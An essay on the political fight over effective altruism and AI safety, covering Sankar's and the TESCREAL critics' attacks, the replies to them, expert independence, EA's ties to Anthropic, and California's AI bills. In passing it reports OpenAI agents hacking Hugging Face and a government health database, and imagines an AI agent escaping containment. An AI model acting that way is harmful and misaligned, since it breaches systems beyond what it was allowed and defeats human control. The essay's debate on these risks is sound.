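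Sankar (2026) argues in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* that effective altruists rank all needs on a single scale, so they have no reason to put the United States ahead of other countries, or even humanity ahead of other species. By the same reasoning, people alive now matter no more than the countless generations who may follow. Compact, a political magazine, similarly complains that effective altruists see it as a defect that people love their own children more than strangers. Sankar also describes effective altruism as the "unseen force" behind discussion of AI safety, with money in the institutions that build AI and in those that seek to govern it. He thinks its supporters want to restrict the public's access to the most important technology of the century, and he compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who believed that their insight into the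 future entitled them to force everyone else to comply.

Fear of AI depends less on universalist ethics than Sankar suggests. A person who cared only about Americans would still want to prevent an AI from killing them all. Universalist ethics matters more when the danger is small or the precautions require large sacrifices. A longtermist might accept years of lost medical progress for a slightly lower risk of extinction, and voters who care mostly about their own families might refuse. Voters are entitled to know about this disagreement over values.

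According to Kanchwala, Sankar cites Bankman-Fried as a warning about motives, since he promised to give away his fortune to protect humanity while he was stealing from his customers. The example shows that a fraudster can use the language of effective altruism, but it doesn't fit Coxon well, because he gave up Anthropic shares that he would soon have owned outright.

In an October interview with CBS, Sankar criticized the movement's psychology rather than its power. *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces part of the interview. Sankar said that many people building AI had filled a "god-shaped hole" with "the machine God of AGI". As evidence, he said that researchers had taken up smoking to show their faith that AI would cure cancer. He called this "mass psychosis" but did not name any of the researchers.

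Palantir's CTO told the newsletter *Stratechery* that he did not regret working with Anthropic and that Palantir was still working with it, according to *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). He can consistently dislike a supplier's politics and use its product. But Palantir gains when governments adopt AI quickly, so readers have reason to consider his interests as well as those of effective altruists, which he asks them to take into account.

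### Hidden influence and democratic consent

Sankar's argument is more persuasive without the reference to Lenin. Decisions about how fast to build AI will affect everyone's work and safety, so the public should make them through its representatives. To do that well, people need to know who is trying to persuade them. If the same few donors pay for the researchers who find a danger, the advocates who publicise it and the experts who advise Congress, what looks like agreement between independent people may be one group's opinion repeated several times. A voter who supports a law because of that apparent agreement has been misled, even if every researcher involved is sincere.

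Some of the evidence supports this case. Compact reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, and that many effective altruists dropped the name after Bankman-Fried's fall, which makes them harder to recognise. The movement's change of focus, which some people who joined to fight malaria may not have expected, adds to the suspicion. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours came to rank the existential risk from AI as the world's most pressing problem.

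The best example is Humans First, a campaign group that makes the case for AI safety to Trump's supporters. More than 60 people loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. But effective altruists had a part in the group's origins, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, and some Trump allies suspect "astroturf", a campaign whose wealthy backers hide behind apparent grassroots support. Conservatives who joined because they thought other conservatives had started it would have good reason to feel deceived. Their signatures are still evidence of what they believe, though, and Bannon has his own views on Silicon Valley.

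Other accusations treat ordinary campaigning as a plot. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative *Stanford Review*, describes a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown through political committees, charities and research groups. But most successful campaigns plan ahead and work with allies, so planning alone is not scandalous. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues more specifically that Coxon already feared AGI before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that an organised network helped him publicise his resignation. This would undermine the popular story of a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified, but his fear could still be sincere, and Goertzel himself thinks it "seems heartfelt".

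The word "undisclosed" is also too strong for much of the money. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, which is partly how critics have traced them. The problem is more that people who hear a warning on television rarely know who funded the speaker's institute. Requiring advocates to name their main funders would deal with that and leave the public free to judge the warning.

Any such rule should cover both sides. The Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found that for more than a year companies or groups had likely paid over 80 influencers on X to share articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts gave no sign of payment. One of the exceptions mentioned Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors and is connected to Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

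Sankar's comparison with revolutionaries fails on the question of consent. The employees who signed the July statement appealed to the White House, and Humans First asked an elected president to make the decision. If the government does nothing, a few companies will set the pace of AI without asking the public either. Sankar could fairly reply that requiring approval before release would also give a few officials and expert advisers great power over what everyone else can use. Who those advisers are and who pays them would then matter a good deal.

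### How this grouping compares with TESCREAL

Both groupings put effective altruism and AI safety together, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | TESCREAL, as Gebru and Torres describe it | The American right's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the bundle | Seven movements from transhumanism to longtermism; both AI safety and accelerationism | Effective altruism, AI safety, their donors and Anthropic; for Andreessen, AI ethics as well |
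| What the critics fear | A wealthy elite that revives eugenic ideas, harms people now and hopes to replace humanity with posthumans | A wealthy elite that puts humanity at large before Americans, restricts AI and lets China win |
| What they want done | Abandon AGI, build systems for defined tasks and give believers less money and influence | Build advanced AI quickly, avoid new safety rules and expose effective altruists' influence |

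The clearest conflict is over how effective altruists have affected the pace of AI. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, accused them of creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Sankar accuses them of trying to keep AI from the public. Each charge has some basis, because effective altruist donors gave money to OpenAI and Anthropic and also to people who want those companies to slow down. A critic can make the movement seem to be speeding AI up or slowing it down by choosing which grants to mention.

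The critics also include each other among the groups they attack. Andreessen counts tech ethics among his enemies, and Torres counts Andreessen among the TESCREALists. The "C" in TESCREAL stands for cosmism, which comes mostly from Goertzel, yet he attacks effective altruists for organising alarm about AGI. Because the label covers both Goertzel and the people he accuses, it is a poor guide to what any of them wants governments to do.

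The two sides make similar arguments about religion and money. Sankar's "machine God" is close to the "Digital God" that Torres warned about in November, and both critics treat hopes for AI as a substitute faith. Both sides also use Bankman-Fried as evidence against Anthropic, and Strom and Torres each published an article doing so on 18 September. An AI safety advocate could satisfy the right by supporting faster development, or satisfy Gebru and Torres by opposing AGI altogether, but no position on AI would satisfy both.

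## The reply that the grouping is guilt by association

Guilt by association is the mistake of condemning people or ideas for their links to others. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer and activist, wrote the most careful reply to Gebru and Torres for the magazine *Asterisk*. James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh were harsher. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they accused the critics of thinking like conspiracy theorists. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog called the acronym a "cheap smear" in *Against TESCREALISM*. After Trump's officials began attacking effective altruism in September 2026, the philosopher Peter Singer and the writer Abi Olvera defended it.

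Most of these writers belong to the movements they defend, and Singer helped launch one of them. That gives them an interest in the outcome, but a reader can check most of their arguments without trusting them. Some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

### Where an idea comes from and whether it is true

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog accuses Torres of this for tracing the seven movements to eugenics through Julian Huxley. The blogger writes that, by this reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The same objection applies to funding, since nobody should think worse of the people who work at the Red Cross if Thiel gave it money.

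This is a good answer to anyone who uses Huxley to dismiss the danger of AI, because his beliefs don't affect whether an AI system will stay under human control. Brennan adds that longtermists and their critics disagree mainly about facts. For example, Toby Ord puts the chance of climate change causing extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks that a longtermist who knew of no larger danger should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think AI and engineered pandemics are more dangerous. Brennan goes too far in saying that philosophy isn't really involved, since values still matter when a risk is small, but the size of the risk is a question of fact.

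Gebru and Torres have a better use for the history, which is to explain why companies are trying to build AGI. Such an explanation has to deal with origins. They also say that eugenic attitudes survive among influential people today, a claim the replies address less. In Truthdig, Torres describes finding an old e-mail in which Bostrom told the extropians that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim.

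Some effective altruists concede part of this. On the EA Forum, one commenter rejected Hughes and Sennesh's talk of conspiracy theories and said there was plenty of support for "liberal eugenics" in these communities, citing a popular forum post that defended it. The commenter also remembered a whole chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on selective breeding. Another reader looked it up and found only one paragraph, in which Bostrom says that a breeding programme would face major political and moral obstacles and probably take many generations.

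Another commenter on Brennan's essay listed Bostrom's early worry about "dysgenic" trends and Singer's view that parents should be free to end the life of a disabled newborn. Someone replied that Bostrom had tried to cover every possible risk, however implausible, and that Singer's argument is about the happiness of the child and the parents, not the gene pool. These are reasonable distinctions, but some leading figures openly support genetic enhancement. A person who finds that repugnant has a good reason not to want them planning humanity's future, but that is not a reason to think AI is safe.

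### Whether the set is arbitrary

The main argument from Bentham's Bulldog is a comparison with democracy. Someone with no good argument against democracy could try to discredit it by inventing an ideology called "Demotism", meaning rule in the name of the people, that also includes fascism and communism. They could then point out that Demotism has killed a great many people. Anyone can do this to any idea, because there is always some set that contains the idea and several terrible things.

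Dave Troy's article in *The Washington Spectator* is a real example of what the blogger complains about. Troy urged readers to consider the TESCREAL ideologies' "alignment with Eurasianism and Putin's agenda". He based part of this link on cosmism, which he traced to Russian philosophers with nationalist views rather than to Goertzel. Because the grouping includes cosmism, Troy could hold its supposed politics against people who had barely heard of it. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has complained that he is treated as a great friend of the cosmists although he has never met one.

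Gebru and Torres aren't responsible for everything that others do with their acronym, and Torres has a good answer to the charge that they invented the grouping. In Truthdig, Torres compares the movements to towns that have sprawled into one another until nobody can find the borders. Each new movement grew out of earlier ones, and many people shaped several of them. The EA Forum commenter agreed, though including cosmism seemed a stretch, and added that Yudkowsky and Bostrom fit nearly all the labels. The comparison with Demotism fails because democracy, fascism and communism have no such common circle of founders and donors.

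But the overlap shows only that the members of the set share a real social history. To judge one member by another, we also need to know that they are alike in the way that matters. Cousins share grandparents and often a surname, but it would be unfair to refuse one a loan because another gambles.

The choice of what to include in the set also matters. Bentham's Bulldog points out that Democratic politics is also influential among people who work on AI, yet has no letter in the acronym. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes a more scholarly version of this complaint in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). He calls the concept "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He also blames the lack of serious academic engagement with it on Gebru and Torres's social media attacks on their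 opponents. Torres replied that the concept is relatively new, that people are using it more often, and that a movement so dangerous and powerful is worth being upset about. This reply explains the tone but doesn't address the missing history. A historian would have to study other influences as well, such as military funding and ordinary scientific curiosity, to show that these seven movements mattered more.

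### One label for people who oppose each other

A label that covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen does little to help a voter decide whether to support a ban on AI research.

Brennan makes this objection but concedes a good deal to the critics. To a medieval peasant, Republicans and Democrats would look very similar, since both believe in elections, the right to criticise rulers and the same laws for everyone. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that there is nothing unique about human minds and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. People in Silicon Valley often don't notice that they hold these assumptions, and Brennan thinks the label can help outsiders to see them.

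Torres makes much more of the similarities. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres describes a map of ideologies five feet wide, with effective altruism and accelerationism about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, says the chance of a catastrophe from AGI is zero or close to it, and many longtermists strongly disagree. But both camps want a civilisation spread across many galaxies, and neither minds if its inhabitants are machines, so long as they are conscious. Torres also quotes people on the cautious side who say much the same. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered "doomer" when somebody on Twitter asked for a name for people who are accelerationists about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few uses of AI.

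Brennan has since found a bigger difference. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone, or to dismantle the asteroid belt and build a home around the sun for immortal people. This partly retracts Brennan's earlier concession that both sides expect the future to become very strange very quickly. Brennan still admits that the two sides resemble each other, and compares their quarrel to Lutherans' special dislike of other kinds of Lutheran. But the quarrel is serious, and Brennan regularly goes to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

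How much the two camps differ depends on what a person is trying to decide. Torres's grouping is useful for deciding whether humanity should become posthuman. But a legislator deciding whether to let a company release a new model needs to know how likely the model is to escape control, and Yudkowsky and Verdon disagree almost completely about that. Like Yudkowsky, Torres wants a halt, perhaps a permanent one, but has criticised him for backing a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that develop dangerous AI. Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce Torres's moratorium without a similar threat.

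The label also puts left-wing and right-wing futurists together. Hughes and Sennesh dislike some of these philosophies, and the billionaires who promote them, but say that each has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They worry that condemning them all discourages the left from thinking about new technology just when it needs to. They were still arguing this in July 2025, when they discussed alternatives to "bourgeois futurism" on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). A commenter under Brennan's essay cites the socialist novelist Iain M. Banks. People in his Culture novels alter their genes and change sex as they please, in a society without racial or gender hierarchy. Transhumanism is therefore a poor guide to someone's politics. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that they are writing about power, and that socialist transhumanists don't run the big AI companies.

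### Beliefs that many members do not hold

Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who accept one of these ideas as if they accepted all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman. Effective altruists and rationalists have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument all the way to an extreme conclusion. Some of them work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Bentham's Bulldog mentions Brian Tomasik, who wants above all to prevent extreme suffering and opposes digital minds and space colonisation.

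Brennan also thinks Torres reads too much into thought experiments. Philosophers argue about repugnant cases all the time, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, and few people conclude that philosophers are dangerous. Brennan admits that effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, but finds little evidence that they have acted on the horrifying ones.

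Olvera (2026) makes a similar complaint about the 2026 campaign in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*. Most of the AI safety people Olvera knows work on practical problems such as cybersecurity, computer chips and export controls, and many would rather not use the name "AI safety". Olvera says a loud minority puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50%, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill found that book's arguments disappointing.

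After many conversations, Olvera suspects that more of the minority believe in a real but smaller chance and express certainty to get people to act. That should worry AI safety advocates more than any link to transhumanism. If it is true, the public has good reason to distrust that minority, whatever its members think about posthumans.

Brennan and Olvera are describing people they know, who may not be typical. Torres's best answer is that the claim was never about everyone. In an FAQ, Torres wrote that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals do not count as TESCREALists. But Torres has been inconsistent. The Truthdig article first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of the movements. Someone who donates to malaria charities through an effective altruist group and reads LessWrong would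 count under the second definition but probably not under the first. Torres can still make a case about Bostrom or Yudkowsky using the strict definition, but a critic using the loose one could dismiss a young researcher who has never thought about digital minds.

A small minority can also do a lot of harm if its members are powerful. A commenter under Brennan's essay notes that Bankman-Fried did not represent most effective altruists but still committed one of the largest frauds in history. Others answered that he did it for ordinary reasons, such as overconfidence and a lack of financial controls. Either way, it makes sense to look hardest at the people with the most money and influence, and to stop assuming that everyone else agrees with them.

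Defenders can misuse association too. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, answers the White House memo's line about "shrimp over families" with the movement's charitable record. He says that effective altruists, through GiveWell and similar groups, have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a strong reply to the claim that effective altruists don't care about people. It would be a weak defence of AI safety, because the movement's charitable record no more makes the warnings about AI true than Bankman-Fried's fraud makes them false.

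Singer has a better argument. Effective altruists warned ten years ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian government health database. That is a reason to take effective altruists' forecasts more seriously, and the hacks are also evidence of the risk regardless of who predicted it.

### When it matters who is speaking

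Most people who hear that AI could cause human extinction cannot check the forecast. They have to rely on the forecasters, so it is reasonable to ask where the forecasters got their views and who pays them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a listener gives a warning about AI a 10% chance of being right. Each expert would endorse the warning 60% of the time if it were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. One endorsement doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, so the listener should now give the warning about an 18% chance of being right. Ten independent endorsements double the odds ten times, to 1,024:9, so the listener should be about 99% sure.

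Now suppose that all ten took the same course and repeat what their teacher concluded. The listener has heard only one independent opinion, so the answer goes back to 18%. If the ten came from three schools that each reached a conclusion independently, they would count as three experts.

| How the ten experts reached their view | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the warning is right |
|---|---|---|
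| Each independently | 1,024 | 99% |
| From three independent schools | 8 | 47% |
| All from one teacher | 2 | 18% |

Even a suspicion of copying makes agreement among experts much weaker evidence. If ten independent experts each have a 60% chance of endorsing a correct warning, all ten will endorse it less than 1% of the time. When all ten agree, the listener should therefore suspect that they got the idea from the same place. If the listener initially thought there was a one-in-ten chance of this, the ten endorsements would raise the probability that the warning is correct only to about 20%.

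AI safety researchers are only partly independent of one another. According to Olvera, the field has built its own training programmes, such as BlueDot, and Coefficient Giving funds much of its research. But some people become worried about AI before they apply for a grant, so a shared funder doesn't prove that their views have a shared source. People in the same circle can also disagree, as MacAskill did with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Ten AI executives who say there is nothing to fear, and who all own shares in AI companies, should also count as fewer than ten independent experts.

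This discount gives the listener no reason to go below the 10% they started with. If all ten experts repeat one teacher, the listener still rises to 18%. If donors would have paid for the same warning whether or not it was true, the endorsements provide no evidence and the listener stays at 10%. Someone who decides that AI is safer than they had thought just because effective altruists say it is dangerous commits the genetic fallacy.

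An outsider's opinion is especially valuable here. If one expert with separate training and funding agrees with the ten who follow the same teacher, the probability that their claim is true rises from 18% to 31%, whereas nine of the original ten hadn't raised it at all. This is why it matters that Hinton and Bengio made their names in neural network research and not on LessWrong.

None of this applies to evidence that the listener can check. Suppose a researcher publishes a test, which anyone can repeat, in which an AI agent breaks out of the computer system meant to contain it. If that result is five times as likely when the warning is right as when it is wrong, it raises the probability that the warning is right from 10% to 36%. The calculation is the same whether Coefficient Giving or Palantir paid for the test. Donors can still affect which tests people run, and a donor who paid only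 for frightening tests could give the public a lopsided picture even if every result were true. A sceptic can address that by running other tests.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of this kind, because the company can confirm that someone broke into its systems and has no reason to flatter effective altruists. But the attack doesn't show how likely extinction is. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is a forecast. A listener who can't follow his reasoning should want to know who else has reached a similar number, and whether they did so independently.

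## The case for keeping the concern about AI and leaving effective altruism

Some people who think advanced AI could kill everyone also think effective altruists should not lead the effort to prevent it. They object to the movement's ties to AI companies, the future it might be willing to accept and the way its members reason. Reminding them of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its source, does not answer these objections, because they already accept that AI could kill everyone.

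Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies to stop them and are too open to handing the future to AI. Williams therefore wants humanists to take the lead, meaning people who want humanity to stay in charge of its own future however capable machines become. Their opponents, "successionists", would accept AI as humanity's successor. AI Frontiers, an online magazine that the Center for AI Safety launched in 2025, published the article on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

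### Ties of money and work

Anyone who may have to ask a government to halt an industry should be able to do without that industry's money. Anthropic's IPO made it harder for effective altruists to do without AI money. The IPO raised more than $81 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that it created billionaires and multimillionaires among staff who are effective altruists or at least "EA-curious".

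If those employees give some of their wealth to AI safety groups, the groups' budgets will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen towards $1 trillion by 28 November. A promised gift of shares would have lost roughly two-fifths of its value in nine days. A law against building self-improving AI could cut the price much further. Donors might support such a law anyway, but a charity that hopes for their money has a reason not to campaign for it, even if everyone involved is honest.

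The personal ties are just as close, and they extend beyond Anthropic's early staff, as people still move from EA organisations to the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes nearly seven years at EA's largest funder, where he came to lead a team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That is a sensible job for someone who thinks a powerful AI's character could matter enormously. But grantmakers who may later want to work at a company are badly placed to call for its closure. People worry about bank regulators who go on to work for banks for the same reason.

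These ties haven't silenced everyone. MIRI took millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and still wants the whole industry to stop. Its president, Nate Soares, criticized Anthropic on the day of its listing in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). AI executives often defend themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure what the right choice is in that position, but he is sure that anyone who joins the race has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that forced the choice on them. He doesn't think Anthropic is doing so.

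Coxon was one of more than 100 people who protested outside Anthropic's headquarters that day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Williams's charge therefore fits EA's big donors and Anthropic's staff much better than it fits AI safety advocates as a whole, many of whom have already made the break Williams wants.

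### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

Six days after Williams's article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The article also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, spoke in favor of keeping people in control, without naming Anthropic.

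Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished an AI that governs people from one that does a job for them, such as driving a car. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). But he did not address his own earlier remarks, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), and Axios stood by its report.

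Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less clear for a hospital. Suppose an AI chooses treatments better than doctors do. A hospital might first ask doctors to check its choices, then check only a sample, and some years later employ nobody who could tell when the AI was wrong. Nobody would have voted for AI to govern medicine. People who worry about a handover often mean this gradual kind, which a promise never to let AI rule does not prevent.

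The Axios report is weak evidence about effective altruism, though. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and "some" could mean very few. We also don't know whether they are effective altruists. The belief that humanity *will* give up control is a forecast, and someone who holds it could dread that outcome.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, makes a more philosophical version of the charge in *Suicidal Compassion*, also in AI Frontiers. He says that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, so if digital minds could be happier and far more numerous than people, a utilitarian could count replacing humanity as an improvement. Many effective altruists are not strict utilitarians, but EA has a disproportionate number of people who take such arguments seriously.

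Effective altruism's organisers are also taking more interest in the welfare of AI systems. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for one of their meetings, lists it among the neglected problems the movement should take up. The same list includes the danger of a few people gaining too much power, so the movement is still concerned about how people will be governed. People can also care whether an AI suffers without wanting it in charge. But someone who thinks switching off an AI might harm it could hesitate to do so, and a humanist would want to know whether a potential leader held that view before choosing them.

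### Rao's complaint about reasoning

Venkatesh Rao worries about how the movement thinks. He has written online alongside the rationalists for nearly twenty years, has close friends among them and credits them with at least as much integrity as he has. He long avoided arguing with them in public, but in September 2026 he decided that they had become too powerful to ignore and wrote an essay subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems."

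Rao asks how a movement with such reasonable aims, like giving money effectively and preventing catastrophes, produced so much strange thought and behaviour. He attributes this to its members combining very abstract moral reasoning, with little grounding in experience, with an unusually strong urge to act on their conclusions. Either trait would be fairly harmless alone, as in a philosopher who reaches a bizarre conclusion but doesn't act on it, or a charity worker who acts with great energy on common sense.

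Rao also complains that effective altruists rarely doubt their own models. Real doubt might mean admitting that a different moral tradition, or someone's practical experience, can reveal something their method has no way to represent. Rao thinks they treat such cases as a call for better analysis, when they should sometimes conclude that their kind of analysis doesn't belong there. This matters much more in a movement that directs careers and large amounts of capital than it would in a small school of philosophy.

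Rao wants others to check and balance the movement's power, which is a milder demand than Williams's and easier to defend. Humanists would have blind spots too, and a field with several independent sources of money and ideas is more likely to notice its mistakes than one that has only changed leaders. But Rao's test of whether a set of ideas has "formed" someone, regardless of whether they call themselves an effective altruist, is too broad. It lets him include almost anyone who estimates the probability of disaster, and some of those people, such as insurers and nuclear engineers, have good reasons to make such estimates.

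### What the field owes effective altruists

Effective altruists can reply that they funded AI safety research when hardly anyone else would. Even AlgorithmWatch, a critic, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on it at hundreds of millions of dollars. When Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, his colleagues summed up the hypotheses they were investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". This was almost four years before ChatGPT, and few universities or governments would have paid a team to study those questions. The Center for AI Safety, which published Williams's article, also received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

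This is a good reason to be grateful to the movement and to trust its judgement on what to fund early. But it doesn't settle who should lead now, just as being a company's first investor doesn't entitle someone to run it forever. Researchers also have other sources of funding now. AlgorithmWatch mentions OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman AI, and Britain's Alignment Project, which is backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. But a researcher who left EA funding for OpenAI's would have made Williams's problem worse. Public money is the more promising alternative, though the politicians who control it have their own views on how fast AI should advance.

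Many effective altruists have already stopped using the name. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a May 2025 post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who now say only that they work on AI safety. They hope to build broader political alliances than a niche ideology with a moralising vocabulary could support. The post warns that they are going too far and could lose the movement's ideals. Outsiders may worry instead that they haven't changed enough. If people drop the name but keep the same donors, friends and beliefs, they confirm the suspicion on the right that effective altruists are hiding. Leaving in Williams's sense would require changing funders as well as the label.

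### Who signs when effective altruism is not in the text

If EA is a political burden, AI safety should find allies more easily without it. Forlini reports a fear that the administration's attacks on EA could undo the emerging agreement on AI rules. Public statements and bills are the obvious places to look for that agreement.

In one early case, critics did object to the ideology. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the largest training runs for six months. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter ignored harms already happening and that the hypothetical risks it raised were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". The letter had not mentioned longtermism. So avoiding EA's vocabulary may do little to win over people who know the organisers.

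Two months later, the heads of the main AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which committed them to no specific action. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

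The other signatories made up for them. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 people eventually joined them. Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, refused to sign because he considered the statement too vague to turn into policy, an objection that had nothing to do with effective altruism.

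Unions and churches went further in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), the nearest thing so far to the humanist leadership Williams wants. Its supporters include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Pause AI also support it, which does not seem to have deterred the unions or the Christian leaders.

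*The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories include Soares, Tegmark, the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The accelerationist Verdon also signed, as did Torres, who gave "Anti-TESCREAL Activist" as an occupation.

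The statement never mentions effective altruism, though its last words, about amassing power "in the name of the greater good", may well allude to it. Hendrycks told Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The phrase "self-serving regulation", which the statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for, helps explain how they could all sign. An accelerationist can read it as a complaint that Anthropic wants too many rules, while the Center for AI Safety's own charge, as Constantin reports it, is that Anthropic lobbied to *weaken* safety bills.

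The organisers' role was also slightly unclear. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" a coalition, but later wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement. Its role was hardly a secret, since the statement's website gives the group's e-mail address. But after the complaints about Humans First, it would have been wiser to state that role plainly from the start.

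### Three bills

Bills are a stricter test than statements, because they create winners and losers. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of the California bills below.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of the largest developers | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, pay for outside audits, and face lawsuits from the state over catastrophic harm | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers |
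| Supporters | The Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Hinton, Bengio and Musk | Encode, the Secure AI Project and Anthropic |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's investment firm, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi | Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association |
| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it |

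Opponents of SB 1047 attacked the people behind it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed "delusional think-tanks" for promoting an illusion of existential risk. Others pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tested AI systems and could profit from compulsory audits, and he gave up his stake. But most of the formal objections were about policy. OpenAI wanted federal rules, Li feared for universities and open-source developers, and Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

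A less ideological campaign may not explain SB 53's success. Wiener had also removed the audits and the liability for catastrophic harm, and bills that require less of companies usually meet less resistance from them, whoever the supporters are. He also drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto, including Li, who was one of the report's leaders. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the company's link to effective altruism did not stop Newsom from signing it.

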